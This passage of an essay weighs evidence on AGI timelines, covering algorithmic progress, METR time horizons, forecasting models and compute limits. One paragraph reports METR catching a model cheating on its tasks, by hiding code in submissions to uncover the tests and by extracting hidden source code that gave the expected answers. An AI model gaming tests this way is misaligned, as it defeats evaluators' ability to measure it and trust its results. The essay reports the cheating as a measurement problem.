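| Hernandez and Brown, images | 1.7-fold | 15-fold | 1.7 years |
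| *Algorithmic progress in language models* | 3-fold | 243-fold | 3.4 years |
| Ho and colleagues | 6-fold | 7,800-fold | 5.6 years |
| MIRI's expectation | 20-fold | 3.2 million-fold | 9.3 years |

Someone who assumes that algorithmic efficiency grows 1.3-fold a year when it actually grows threefold will underestimate effective compute by a factor of 65 after five years. If it grew 20-fold a year, better methods would matter far more than new chips.

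### Why the rates differ so widely

Some of the disagreement comes from measuring different things. Hernandez and Brown studied images, and the 2024 language estimate covers only pretraining, the main training run, while MIRI's also includes post-training. Estimates also depend on the level of performance chosen as the target. Epoch AI points out that an easy target makes better methods look unimportant, because early models can reach it with a little more compute. With a hard target, better methods seem to explain nearly all of the progress.

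MIRI was also measuring "catch-up" progress, which is how quickly developers find ways to reach an already achieved level of capability with less compute. One way is distillation, in which a small model learns from a larger one's outputs. Epoch AI gives the example of DistilBERT, which kept 97% of a larger model's capabilities while using about 3% of the larger model's training compute. The reduction looks much smaller if one also counts the compute spent on the larger model, but researchers usually leave that out.

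Developers also rarely publish their training compute, so a trend line may rest on a handful of estimates. GPT-5 came out about a month after xAI's Grok 4 and performed about as well with roughly a fifth of the training compute. Extending that fivefold monthly gain over a year would give an implausible 5¹², or about 244 million-fold, improvement.

*The nature of LLM algorithmic progress (v2)* lists three sources that all give a halving time of six to eight months, but one of them is a guess by Anthropic's chief executive. Epoch AI's best guess is tenfold progress a year once post-training is included, with an 80% interval from twofold to fiftyfold. I would not put much weight on the difference between tenfold and the roughly threefold yearly progress that the halving time implies.

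The term "algorithmic progress" may also be misleading. In *Most Algorithmic Progress is Data Progress* (2025), Beren Millidge argues that developers have gained most from better training data. He compares Llama 2, which was trained mainly on loosely filtered web pages, with the later Qwen3, which was trained on vast amounts of synthetic mathematics, code and multiple-choice questions intended to raise its test scores. Llama 2 is probably better at recalling old, obscure forum posts, but benchmarks don't measure that ability.

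Dwarkesh Patel and J. Han tested the claim in *Pretraining progress is mostly data* (2026). They trained small models using combinations of the public recipes and public datasets from each year from 2019 to 2025. Better data reduced the compute needed by a factor of 12, and better recipes reduced it by a factor of 3.7. Together they reduced it by a factor of 1.57 a year, or about 15 over the six years, much less than the 44 that multiplying the two factors would give. Patel and Han suspect that careful filtering matters less for large models, which have the capacity to learn from lower-quality text.

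If Millidge is right, the forecasters can still say that none of this progress required neuroscience. But a gain from choosing data that resembles the tests does less to bring AGI closer, and developers can't keep improving models indefinitely by filtering the same web pages.

### Do better methods depend on more compute?

Many forecasts multiply physical compute by the gain from better methods, treating the two as independent. *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* (Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues, 2025) presents evidence that the gain depends heavily on the amount of compute.

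The researchers began with ablations, experiments that remove or replace one part of a system to see how much it contributes. They took a small modern transformer and swapped in older versions of its components, such as the optimiser (the rule for adjusting weights) and the way it represents word order. Most of the modern components saved less than a factor of two in compute. Multiplying the separate gains, including the switch to transformers from an older design, predicted a 21.7-fold saving, but the changes together saved only 7.9-fold. The 2024 language study had implied a total gain of about 22,000-fold.

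To look for the rest, they trained the two designs at a range of sizes. The older design was the long short-term memory network (LSTM), a recurrent network that was standard for language before 2017. The reducible part of the transformer's loss fell in proportion to compute raised to the power −0.093, and the LSTM's to the power −0.067. It follows that if an LSTM uses compute *C*, the transformer's saving over it grows as:

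*C*^(1 − 0.067/0.093) = *C*^0.28

Each tenfold increase in compute therefore nearly doubles the transformer's advantage. If this trend is extrapolated to the compute budgets typical of notable models in 2023, switching from LSTMs to early transformers cuts the compute needed by a factor of 352. Dividing compute between parameters and data as Hoffmann and colleagues recommended cuts it by a further factor of 3.7, and this gain also grows with compute. All the other changes together cut it by a factor of 2.6. The combined reduction is roughly 3,360-fold, and the two changes whose gains grow with compute account for 88% of it on a logarithmic scale.

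The measured rate of algorithmic progress depends on the starting point. If developers stopped inventing anything and just trained ever larger transformers of one modern type, their methods would appear to improve by about 63% a year when compared with LSTMs, but not at all when compared with ordinary transformers.

The exact numbers are uncertain because the largest model in these experiments had only 29 million parameters and the extrapolation covers about five orders of magnitude. Changing the gap between the two exponents by a quarter can move the total anywhere from 485 to 35,860, although the scale-dependent changes still account for most of it. The study also left out reinforcement learning and did not test data. The 2024 study looked for changes in the exponents and concluded they were negligible, but it relied on published results, in which newer methods and larger budgets usually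 appear together. Even small controlled experiments are therefore better evidence on whether the exponents change.

Forethought's *Notes on Implications of Scale-Dependent Algorithms* argues that Gundlach and colleagues may have understated how much the gains from algorithmic progress depend on scale. They credited mixture-of-experts models, which use only some of their parameters for each token, with a constant twofold saving in compute. Other researchers have estimated sevenfold or twentyfold savings that grow with scale.

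For forecasters, this matters most if the growth of compute slows. Suppose AGI needs a thousand times today's effective compute. If physical compute grows fivefold a year and methods improve threefold, developers reach AGI in 2.6 years. If the growth of physical compute falls to 1.5-fold and methods still improve threefold, the wait is 4.6 years. But if all the improvement in methods had come from scale, it would slow too, to about 1.3-fold a year, and the wait would be ten years. The actual wait would probably be somewhere between 4.6 and ten years. A forecaster who expects fivefold growth to continue can largely ignore the problem, but one who expects money or electricity to run short should lower both growth rates.

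If a missing design's advantage grows with compute, the design becomes harder to overlook as compute increases. Forethought imagines a world in which nobody had invented the transformer by 2026, and argues that even a clumsy version would then beat an LSTM so easily that researchers would notice. A commentator in *Algorithmic Improvement Is Probably Faster Than Scaling Now* makes a related claim, that most past innovations would never have happened if compute had stayed at the same price. Both points support Kokotajlo's view that more compute reduces the need for insight.

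On the other hand, such a method may look unremarkable in a small experiment. Kokotajlo's cheapest form of search, which tests many small networks and enlarges the best one, could therefore discard the design that AGI needs. Researchers would have to run more of their tests at large scale, where each one is expensive.

### Cheaper abilities and new ones

Measures of algorithmic progress track how quickly systems come to need less compute to match a level of performance that has already been reached. These measures are not enough to support the forecasters' argument, because AGI requires abilities that no system yet has.

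In the formula used by Ho and colleagues, a method that reaches a given level of capability with less compute also produces a more capable model when the developer uses the original amount. They estimate that leading models gained 0.55 units of capability a year, and would have gained about 0.3 with no growth in training compute. If that is right, better methods account for more than half of recent progress at the frontier.

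Distillation is an exception. Epoch AI explains that it lets developers reach an existing level of capability with less compute, but does not give them a better model for the compute they already had. A rate of algorithmic progress that includes a lot of distillation, as MIRI's may, is therefore a poor guide to when new abilities will appear, though it is more useful for predicting how soon other companies will catch up.

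The formula also fails when an old method levels off. If no amount of compute would give an LSTM some ability, then the compute saving from a method that provides it is infinite or, as Gundlach and colleagues put it, undefined. Sceptics who think AGI needs a missing idea mean this sort of advance. Cotra treated breakthroughs, which make an impossible task feasible, separately from steady improvements. But nobody can use a record of threefold annual savings to calculate when the next breakthrough will come.

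The record of large advances supports short timelines less well than the smooth curves do. Gundlach and colleagues estimate that the transformer alone accounts for 72% of the gains from 2012 to 2023 on a logarithmic scale. If advances of that size arrive at random about once every eleven years, there is a 37% chance of at least one in the next five years and an 8% chance of two or more. One event is hardly enough to establish a rate, and far more people work on AI now than in 2012. Some would count reasoning training as a second such advance, since it greatly improved performance on hard problems. Still, someone who thinks AGI requires two more advances as large as the transformer should not expect it soon just because training takes less compute every month.

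### How much did neuroscience contribute?

Convolution is the clearest case of a method that came from research on the brain. Around 1960, David Hubel and Torsten Wiesel found cells in the visual cortex of cats that respond to lines at particular angles in one small part of the visual field. Other cells respond to the same line over a wider area, as if they were combining the first group's signals. Kunihiko Fukushima built a network modelled on this arrangement in 1980, and in 1989 Yann LeCun and colleagues trained a similar one with backpropagation to read handwritten digits.

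Reinforcement learning came more from psychology than from the study of neurons. Richard Sutton and Andrew Barto drew on experiments in animal conditioning when they developed temporal-difference learning, in which a program learns from changes in its own predictions of reward. The algorithm later helped to explain the brain. In 1997, Wolfram Schultz, Peter Dayan and Read Montague showed that dopamine neurons behave much like the algorithm's error signal.

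Researchers developed attention, despite its psychological name, to solve an engineering problem in machine translation. Early neural translation programs had to compress a whole sentence into one list of numbers, and they did badly on long sentences. In 2014 Dzmitry Bahdanau, Kyunghyun Cho and Yoshua Bengio let the program refer back to the original words and give each one a weight. The transformer's designers later built almost the entire network around this operation.

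In a 2017 review in the journal *Neuron*, Demis Hassabis and colleagues argued that neuroscience is important to AI. One of their examples was experience replay, which DeepMind used in its program for playing Atari games. The program stores past events and learns from them repeatedly, much as the hippocampus seems to replay an animal's experiences while it rests. But Long-Ji Lin had already used replay in 1992 to help robots learn from fewer trials, so it is hard to say how much knowledge of the brain contributed.

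Recent improvements offer much less support for Hassabis's view. None of the transformer components that Gundlach and colleagues tested obviously came from a new discovery about the brain. Noam Shazeer, who introduced one of them in 2020, said he could not explain why it worked and credited "divine benevolence". Vision transformers have since shown that, with enough data, networks can also work without convolution.

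I think this evidence favours the forecasters, at least for the period since 2012. It's weaker for earlier decades, because by 2012 researchers already had artificial neurons, layered networks and convolution, all of which came partly from ideas about brains. We can't know whether engineers would have found them anyway. But the ideas about brains that helped were few, simple and often old by the time anyone used them. Fukushima built his network about twenty years after Hubel and Wiesel's discovery, and he didn't need a wiring diagram of the brain. If AGI requires another such idea, neuroscientists may already have published it.

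### Can AI find the missing design?

Even if people would need decades to find the design, AI systems might find it sooner. Davidson added this possibility to Cotra's model in 2023. In the extended model, AI takes over a larger share of research tasks as effective compute grows. This speeds up research on methods and chips, which raises effective compute further. According to Astral Codex Ten, adding this loop moved the model's median date for AGI from 2053 to 2043.

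The strength of the loop depends on how quickly ideas get harder to find. Suppose that doubling all the research ever done on AI methods multiplies their efficiency by 2^*r*. Progress accelerates if *r* is above 1, because automated researchers improve themselves faster than the problems get harder, but it fades if *r* is below 1 unless developers add more chips or people. Epoch AI reports that estimates of *r* fall on both sides of 1. The estimates would be higher if algorithms had progressed faster than the studies assumed. Accounting for scale dependence would lower them, because some of the gains that the studies attribute to research came from larger training runs. Epoch AI's writer leans towards thinking that limited compute will prevent an explosion.

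AI companies' own figures for 2026 suggest that AI already does much of the work of AI research and development. In *When AI builds itself*, published in June, Anthropic said that its model Claude had written more than 80% of the code the company merged in May. In September it said that Claude "leads" 26% of its AI research and development, up from under 1% in February, though humans supervise Claude and Anthropic's own models did the rating. The same month, OpenAI said it had an "automated research intern" able to do well-defined tasks that would take a skilled researcher a few days.

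None of these figures measures how much faster research has become, because writing code is only part of research and a company can merge more code without making more discoveries. An Epoch AI analysis from September 2026 found that the leading score on its capabilities index had risen by about 14 points a year since September 2024, with no sustained doubling in pace. Research may still have become faster if the problems have also become harder, but the extra work has not yet produced an obvious acceleration in results.

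Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues (2026), in *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement*, estimate the strength of the loop more directly. They multiply three quantities: the gain in efficiency from more research effort, the gain in capability from more efficient methods, and the gain in research effort from more capable AI. If the product exceeds 1, progress can accelerate without more staff or chips. On their calibration, such acceleration requires each extra point on Epoch AI's index to raise research productivity by at least 15%. Using engineers' reported gains, they estimate that each point has raised it by about 9% since coding agents appeared.

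The loop therefore has about 0.6 of the strength it needs to sustain itself, but it could still speed up progress considerably. An initial gain leads to a second gain 0.6 times as large, then a third 0.36 times as large, and so on. Including the initial gain, the total is 2.5 times the original. If the loop stayed at that strength while staff and chips kept growing, methods would eventually improve about two and a half times as fast as they would without the feedback. The calculation is rough, and Cunningham and colleagues think the loop has been getting stronger. *Recursive Criticality of AI Self-Improvement (2026)* derives a similar threshold and says that AI development could cross it before anyone notices faster progress.

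An acceleration could also be limited to part of the work. If two processes each use half the compute in training and AI makes one of them 100 times more efficient, training as a whole becomes only about twice as efficient, because the other process still uses as much compute as before. Cunningham and colleagues expect AI to help most where researchers can check a result with few resources, such as making existing models run faster, and less with new architectures, which take a lot of resources to test.

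That is a problem for anyone relying on automation to find a missing design, because AGI may need a new architecture whose advantages show up only in large training runs. Improving data looks easier to automate. Patel and Han report Ryan Greenblatt's observation that AI researchers could train models on different datasets and compare them. Forethought's *Data bottlenecks won’t prevent an intelligence explosion* (2026) argues that data shortages would slow an AI-driven acceleration without stopping it. Automated research could bring AGI much closer within a few years if all that is needed is better data and many small refinements. But if AGI needs another idea as important as the transformer, AI systems will have to become good at research that is much harder to check.

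## Can AGI be dated from performance trends alone?

Forecasters who extend a performance trend don't have to know what AGI requires. Cotra's 2020 model needed estimates of the brain's computation and of how efficiently a machine would learn. Extending a performance trend requires neither, because the trend already reflects the combined effect of larger training runs, better methods and better data, even if no one can separate their contributions.

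Forecasters need a suitable scale, though, and scores on ordinary benchmarks aren't comparable from one test to the next. As Second Thoughts' *Finally, A Way to Measure AI Progress; Everyone's Misreading It* points out, nobody can forecast benchmark scores for the AI of 2035 because the tests that would challenge it don't exist yet. In 2025 METR proposed rating tasks by how long they take people, a scale with no upper limit.

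### How METR measures a time horizon

Kwa and colleagues at METR introduced the measure in *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* (2025). A model's 50% time horizon is the length of task, in skilled-human time, that the model completes half the time. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* describes the procedure:

1. METR assembles over a hundred tasks, mostly in software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity, that a program can score.
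2. It pays professionals to do most of them as fast as they can, and takes the geometric mean of the successful times. For some tasks it uses an expert's estimate instead.
3. It gives the AI model tools and runs it six times on each task.
4. It fits an S-shaped curve that relates the chance of success to the logarithm of the human time, and finds where the curve crosses 50%.

The curve has this form:

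ln(*p* ÷ (1 − *p*)) = *β* × log₂(*H* ÷ *t*)

Here *p* is the chance of success on a task that takes a person *t* hours, *H* is the 50% time horizon, and *β* determines how quickly *p* falls as tasks get longer. When *t* equals *H*, the right-hand side is zero and *p* is 50%.

The horizon measures how difficult tasks are, not how long the AI works on them, and AI agents usually finish several times faster than people. A model also doesn't have a 50% chance of success on every task at its horizon. On tasks that take people 90 minutes to three hours, GPT-5 always succeeded on about a third, always failed on another third, and had mixed results on the rest.

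Most of the values in the table come from *Why it's getting harder to measure AI performance* (Lee, 2026). The figure for Claude Opus 4.5 comes from *METR have released Time Horizons 1.1*.

| Model | Released | 50% time horizon |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 | 2022 | 30 seconds |
| GPT-4 | March 2023 | 4 minutes |
| o1 | December 2024 | 40 minutes |
| GPT-5 | August 2025 | 3 hours |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | November 2025 | 5 hours 20 minutes |
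| Claude Opus 4.6 | February 2026 | 12 hours |

METR evaluated an early version of Claude Mythos Preview in March 2026 and put its time horizon at 16 hours or more. It warned that measurements above 16 hours are unreliable with this set of tasks, so forecasters cannot safely use higher values from the series.

Kwa and colleagues found that the horizon had doubled about every seven months since 2019, and possibly faster since 2024. In January 2026, METR (2026) re-estimated the horizons of 14 models using a larger set of tasks. The new estimates were mostly within the old margins of error, but the estimated doubling time fell from 165 days to 131 for the period since 2023, and from 109 days to 89 for the period since 2024. Many people now use four months as a round figure. Over a year, the horizon would grow 3.3-fold if it doubled every seven months, eightfold if every four months and 17-fold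 if every 89 days.

So far, forecasters have underestimated AI progress more often than they have overestimated it. In January 2026 Cotra, who now works at METR, predicted a horizon of 24 hours by the end of the year, with a 20% chance of more than about 40 hours. By early March, in *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)*, Cotra (2026) thought this forecast was much too conservative.

### From sixteen hours to a working year

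A working month is about 167 hours and a working year about 2,000. Starting from 16 hours, the horizon has to double 3.4 times to reach a month (log₂(167 ÷ 16)) and 7.0 times to reach a year. The table counts from mid-March 2026 and also includes a task of ten working years, which the horizon reaches after 10.3 doublings.

| Length of task at 50% success | Doubling every 89 days | Every 4 months | Every 7 months |
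|---|---|---|---|
| Working month | January 2027 | May 2027 | March 2028 |
| Working year | November 2027 | July 2028 | April 2030 |
| Ten working years | September 2028 | August 2029 | March 2032 |

A threshold ten times longer delays the date by about ten months at the fastest rate and 23 months at the slowest. This makes the method look less fragile than biological anchors, whose medians differ by a factor of 10¹³. All nine dates fall before the middle of 2032. Two people who disagree about whether AGI needs a month-long or a year-long horizon may differ by less than a year on when it will arrive.

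That is reassuring only if some horizon on this scale corresponds to AGI. In August 2026 the AI Futures Project acknowledged that nobody knows which horizon would be enough to automate coding, or whether any finite horizon would. A model could complete year-long programming tasks half the time and still be unable to run a laboratory or negotiate a contract.

The trend might also accelerate. A person who can manage a one-year project can usually manage a two-year one, so later doublings may be easier than earlier ones. If the first doubling takes four months and each later one takes 10% less time than the one before, the horizon reaches a working year in December 2027 instead of July 2028. It would become infinite in July 2029, 40 months after the start. The AI Futures Project says that people strongly disagree about how much acceleration to expect, and that their predictions can differ vastly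 as a result.

The starting point is uncertain too. METR's 95% confidence interval for Claude Opus 4.6 ran from 5.3 to 66 hours, a 12-fold range equivalent to 11 months of progress at the fastest rate and more than two years at the slowest.

### The AI Futures Project's model

The AI Futures Project turns such trends into probabilities. Its model first predicts when AI will reach the "Automated Coder" milestone, the point at which the leading AI company would rather lay off its human software engineers than stop using AI for software engineering. The model then simulates how quickly AI takes over the rest of AI research. The project defines AGI as an AI at least as good as top human experts at virtually all cognitive tasks, a stricter standard than matching a capable person.

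The original version used METR's time horizons to estimate how much effective compute an Automated Coder needs. The August update added two other ways to estimate it. One is based on the revenue of the leading AI company, which has grown tenfold for every 15 points on Epoch AI's capabilities index. The other, which the forecasters prefer, is based on coding uplift, meaning how many times faster engineers work with AI than without it. In a simplified form, they assume that uplift minus one grows exponentially:

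months to Automated Coder = *D* × log₂((*U*ₐ − 1) ÷ (*U*₀ − 1))

Kokotajlo's median estimates are an uplift of 2 today (*U*₀), an uplift of 20 from an Automated Coder (*U*ₐ), and a doubling time of 5 months for uplift minus one (*D*). Uplift minus one therefore has to grow from 1 to 19. That takes 4.2 doublings, or 21 months, which gives a date of about May 2028 for the Automated Coder.

His estimate of today's uplift is only loosely tied to measurements. A METR study found engineers working 1.04 to 1.2 times as fast with AI, though METR thought selection effects made this figure too low. Anthropic's staff reported a fourfold gain in April 2026. With his other two estimates unchanged, an uplift of 1.04 moves the date to spring 2030, and an uplift of 4 moves it to autumn 2027. The doubling time comes partly from surveys in which Anthropic employees' estimates rose from 1.25 to 4 in seven months.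 But the 1.25 is a median for heavy users of Anthropic's coding tool and the 4 is a geometric mean, so part of the rise may come from comparing different measures.

All three methods gave similar dates for an Automated Coder, which the forecasters found somewhat encouraging. The agreement is weaker evidence than it looks, because the same people chose the parameters for each method, mostly by judgement. They tried not to look at the results while choosing, but admit they may have been unconsciously biased towards their existing views.

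They also adjust the model's output by hand. Lifland moves his forecast later to allow for unknown mistakes in the model and for data shortages. Brendan Halstead thought the model's 70% chance of an Automated Coder by January 2030 was too confident and lowered it to 60%. Kokotajlo moved his date a month earlier, partly because progress seemed to be about 75% as fast as in *AI 2027*, his group's 2025 scenario.

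These forecasts have moved a long way in a year. AI Productivity's *AI Timeline Forecasters Just Moved Their Predictions 1.5 Years Closer* (2026) reports that in April 2026 Kokotajlo moved his median for an Automated Coder from late 2029 to mid-2028, and Lifland moved his from early 2032 to mid-2030. Their August medians were slightly earlier. By November, Lifland and colleagues expected a superhuman AI researcher, a harder milestone, in 2027. All the dates since August are conditional on developers going as fast as technology allows, so a deliberate pause would not count against them.

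The main reason for the November change was a METR investigation of Anthropic. METR estimated that Anthropic's models had been improving 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before (95% confidence interval 1.5 to 2.8), according to The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?* METR attributed most of this to AI's help with research and ruled out faster growth in training compute as the cause. However, Naam cites an analysis by the economists Alex Imas and Luis Garicano in which higher spending and other inputs appear to explain much of the acceleration. He also points out that Anthropic had METR redact the most important evidence, which makes the finding hard for outsiders to check.

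A much larger group expects AGI far later. *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines*, a survey published by the Forecasting Research Institute in June 2026, reports that the median expert gave an 80% chance of AGI before 2100 and, if it arrives by then, a median date of 2050. People with strong forecasting records gave 2047. The experts' two figures together imply only about a 40% chance of AGI by 2050.

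The institute counts a system as AGI only if it outperforms a 90th-percentile professional in every occupation that is mainly non-physical. A single occupation that is hard to automate could delay that by years after AI had automated most office work, so the definition explains part of the gap. It can't explain all of it, because the AI Futures Project's definition is also demanding. The rest comes from disagreement about whether to trust the trends. The institute itself has said that recent benchmark results suggest its median expert is substantially underestimating progress.

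### Success half the time

Critics object to the 50% threshold because an employee who failed at half their tasks would soon lose their job. Naam puts the 80% horizon of Claude Mythos Preview at about four hours. Together with a 50% horizon of 16 hours, this implies that the odds of success double each time the length of the task halves. On that curve, the model would succeed 99% of the time only on tasks of about ten minutes.

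METR doesn't publish 99% horizons, because measuring them would take many more short tasks and a few broken ones could ruin the result. But it has found similar trends at 50% and 80%, and expects the same at higher levels of reliability. If so, demanding more reliability delays the date by a fixed number of doublings. Going from 50% to 99% takes 6.6 more doublings, which adds 1.6 years at the fastest rate and almost four at the slowest. This is a good reply as long as the trends stay parallel.

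### Tidy tasks and real work

In *Against the METR graph*, Witkin argues that METR's measure is almost no evidence of whether AI will replace knowledge workers. He quotes METR's own list of differences between its tasks and real ones: a program can score every METR task, none involves working with or against other agents, few limit resources, and few punish mistakes. He also objects that METR timed a very small and unrepresentative group of people.

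Marcus, in *The latest AI scaling graph*, praises the tasks but considers human time a flawed measure of difficulty. One task, writing a program to match payments across time zones and currencies, has a 3,000-word specification and took experts nearly 24 hours on average. In a real job, much of the programmer's work would have been finding out what the specification should say.

METR agrees with much of this. Its testers lack the background knowledge of someone who already works on a project, so a two-hour task is one a new hire could do in two hours. Naam reports estimates that an expert in the field may be up to ten times faster. METR has also found that AI agents do worse on messier tasks, and that their performance drops substantially when people judge the whole result instead of running automatic tests.

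METR's main reply is that the trend extends beyond its own tasks. *How Does Time Horizon Vary Across Domains?* (METR, 2025) looked at areas such as self-driving and the use of ordinary computer programs. The data were rougher, but they showed similar exponential growth from very different starting points. METR expects horizons across all economically valuable work to vary by several orders of magnitude. A field whose horizon is a thousand times shorter than programming's is ten doublings behind, which is 2.4 years at the fastest rate and nearly six at the slowest. AGI has to do nearly all cognitive work, so its date depends more on the fields that lag behind than on programming.

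In November 2026 Kinniment and colleagues added much longer and more open-ended tasks. According to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), which relays a report by MIT Technology Review, some abilities are still growing exponentially, but models are weaker where a task requires judgement. METR asked models to design new AI evaluations, and its staff considered none of the designs useful. Models also did worse than people at rating philosophical arguments. These are single results without a trend, so they don't show how long the weakness will last.

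### Problems with the recent measurements

METR can only measure a model's horizon if its tasks include some that the model fails. METR's *February 2026 progress report* (2026) said that even its expanded task set was nearly exhausted. Cotra adds that there are few very long tasks, and that METR has more often had to guess how long these take people. Lee observes that this makes it hard to tell whether the apparent acceleration of early 2026 was real or a statistical accident. A forecaster who uses the 89-day doubling time therefore relies heavily on the least certain part of the series.

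Cheating makes the scores even harder to interpret. When METR (2026) evaluated OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol in June, it detected more cheating than in any other public model it had tested with the same basic set-up. In one task the model hid code in its intermediate submissions to reveal the tests it would have to pass. In another it extracted hidden source code that gave the expected answer. METR said its estimate of the model's time horizon depended heavily on how it detected and treated such attempts. Counting them as failures may understate the model's ability, because it might have solved some of those tasks without cheating.

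METR has also tried a measure that avoids timing people on each task. Its "expenditure horizon" is the budget at which a person and an AI agent achieve the same improvement. The Decoder's *METR introduces a new metric* describes a test based on a public contest to train a small language model as fast as possible. METR estimated that people spend about $2,500 on each 1% gain in speed. The six AI models had horizons between zero and $3,300, and only GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.8 made improvements large enough to count, about 1% and 1.5%. The human figure is very uncertain, but the result supports the view that agents are good value on small jobs and fall behind on large ones.

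### What happens inside the companies

Naam bases his objection on records of real work. He calculates that AI succeeds 80% of the time on tasks of about 16 minutes at OpenAI, after allowing for ambiguous requests and faulty tools, and about nine minutes at Google. Estimates that combine METR's chart with Epoch AI's index are 33 and 41 times longer.

A constant gap of that size would only delay the forecasts by about five doublings. Naam's more important claim is that the gap is widening. The figures in OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) allow a rough check. Between March and October, agents' estimated success rate rose from 23% to 46% on research tasks that would take a person two to four hours, and from 13% to 35% on tasks of four to eight hours. Fitting METR's curve to the middle of each range gives these horizons:

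| Success rate | March 2026 | October 2026 | Doubling time |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 51 minutes | 2 hours 13 minutes | 5 months |
| 80% | 13 minutes | 16 minutes | 19 months |

The 80% row is an extrapolation to tasks much shorter than those in the data, and researchers may have given the agents different work as the agents improved. Even so, both sides seem partly right. At 50% success, OpenAI's agents improved nearly as fast as the forecasters' trend, although from a much lower level. At 80% they hardly improved, which contradicts METR's expectation that reliability will keep pace.

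If both rates continued, agents would complete year-long research tasks 50% of the time by about November 2030, but 80% of the time only by about 2047. Seven months of data is too little for a serious forecast of 2047, but the calculation shows how much the short timelines depend on reliability improving faster.

The forecasters can reply that AI doesn't need to finish a task alone to speed up research. An agent that fails half the time still saves work if a researcher can quickly recognise the failures, and coding uplift measures that saving directly. OpenAI's success rates ranged from 79% for monitoring training runs to 25% for writing the code that runs finished models, so researchers can give agents the jobs they do well. This is a good defence of a forecast about faster AI research, but it is less convincing for AGI, which has to do the remaining jobs too.

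### Can the inputs keep growing?

METR uses an exponential trend because it fitted models released between 2019 and March 2025 much better than a straight line or a hyperbola. But an S-shaped curve also looks exponential in its early stages, and METR points out that small differences in the early data would imply very different ceilings for such a curve. A forecaster therefore can't tell from the performance data when growth will slow, and has to look at what produces the growth.

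Epoch AI's *Can AI Scaling Continue Through 2030?* (2024) estimated the largest training run that each physical constraint would allow by 2030. Electricity would limit a run to about 2 × 10²⁹ FLOP, chips to about 9 × 10²⁹ and data to about 2 × 10³⁰, all with wide margins of error. The lowest limit is 2,000 times the 10²⁶ FLOP that the largest runs of 2025 exceeded, which leaves room for almost five years of fivefold annual growth.

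Money may run short sooner, because Anthropic can sustain its fourfold annual growth in spending on compute and infrastructure only if its revenue grows almost as fast. The AI Futures Project already expects Anthropic's revenue growth to slow from tenfold a year to five- to sevenfold.

Toby Ord's estimate of the cost of reasoning training suggests that the boost from it may also be temporary. *METR Time Horizons* predicts that growth will return to a slower pace in 2026 or 2027, once reinforcement learning accounts for a sizable share of compute spending. Its median forecast is still AGI within three years. Ord expects appreciable slowing from 2027.

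The delay to the forecast dates depends on whether only physical compute slows down or methods slow too. Suppose the time horizon rises as a fixed power of effective compute, so that its doubling time is inversely proportional to the logarithm of effective compute's annual growth factor. Suppose also that the horizon doubles every four months when physical compute grows fivefold a year and methods improve threefold, which makes effective compute grow 15-fold. If physical growth falls to 1.5-fold while methods keep improving at the same rate, the doubling time rises to 7.2 months. If methods also slow to 1.3-fold, because their gains depended on scale, it rises to about 16 months. The table shows when the horizon would reach a working year.

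| What slows | Slowdown starts in January 2027 | Slowdown starts in January 2028 |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | July 2028 | July 2028 |
| Physical compute only | October 2029 | December 2028 |
| Physical compute and methods | March 2033 | February 2030 |

The timing of a slowdown matters as much as its severity. If it started in 2028, the horizon would already be about 660 hours, with fewer than two doublings to go. If it started in 2027, the horizon would be about 80 hours, and the slowdown could delay AGI by more than four years. If AGI needs a ten-year horizon or much higher reliability, more doublings remain, and a slowdown in either year would matter more.

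AI's help with research could offset some of the slowdown, as the AI Futures Project's model assumes. The model also assumes that compute and the number of human researchers will grow more slowly in later years. This is one reason its forecasts have a long tail of late dates. If AI does not automate coding while these inputs are growing quickly, the remaining progress could take much longer.

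## Which missing abilities could still rule out short timelines?

Many objections to short timelines point to an ability that people have and AI systems seem to lack, such as learning from little data or understanding the physical world. By Kokotajlo's test, such an objection succeeds only if AGI needs the ability and researchers are unlikely to achieve it soon.

### Learning from less data

Children can learn a language from fewer than 100 million words. *Findings of the BabyLM Challenge* (Warstadt, Mueller and colleagues, 2025) says that language models typically need 1,000 to 10,000 times as many and still do worse than people on many tests. By this ratio, the gap in sample efficiency has grown. Meta trained Llama 3.1 in 2024 on about 15 trillion tokens, perhaps 11 trillion words, which is over 100,000 times a child's total. But the ratio exaggerates the problem. Developers use that much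 text partly because they have it, and from it the model learns law, chemistry and several languages as well as how to talk.

The BabyLM Challenge, a contest that began in 2023, tests how far better methods can reduce the need for data. Its main tracks limit training text to 10 million or 100 million words, according to *A retrospective analysis on the use of LLMs to study infant syntax* (2026). The first round drew over 30 entries, and on the contest's tests the winners outscored models trained on trillions of words. Many entrants trained their models on easy text first and harder text later, but this mostly failed. After the 2024 round, the organisers reported that entries using more compute generally did better, even though the amount of text was fixed.

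Extra compute can therefore make up for some missing data. But the tests mostly cover grammar and basic comprehension, and none of the winning models could hold a conversation the way a twelve-year-old can.

Kokotajlo wrote a strong version of the objection himself. He argued in it that AI can get plenty of data for driving lorries or answering calls, but AI limited to such work would not transform the world. To do that, it would have to run companies, lead armies or design chips. A slow learner would make many expensive mistakes in these jobs, and the world might change before it had enough experience. Researchers have also tried for decades to make networks learn from less data. Larger networks need less, but if the trend continues, networks a few orders of magnitude larger will still need more than people do. Finding a better design might take a search nearly as long as evolution's. Efficient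 learning also shouldn't require a brain-sized network, so decades of failure with small networks suggest that large ones may fail too.

The scaling formula of Hoffmann and colleagues supports the claim about size. With the corrected constants, an infinitely large network would need about 190 billion tokens to match the loss that Chinchilla reached with 1.4 trillion. Increasing size alone would therefore reduce the data requirement by a factor of about seven. That is still over 1,000 times a child's total, and better methods would have to make up the difference. The comparison is rough, because the formula describes the methods of 2022 and no child learns to predict web pages as well as Chinchilla does.

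Kokotajlo did not accept the argument. He had built it from made-up claims that would persuade him if they were true. He hadn't checked them, and he thought some were false. He also suspected that the argument resembled the plausible but mistaken objections to flight.

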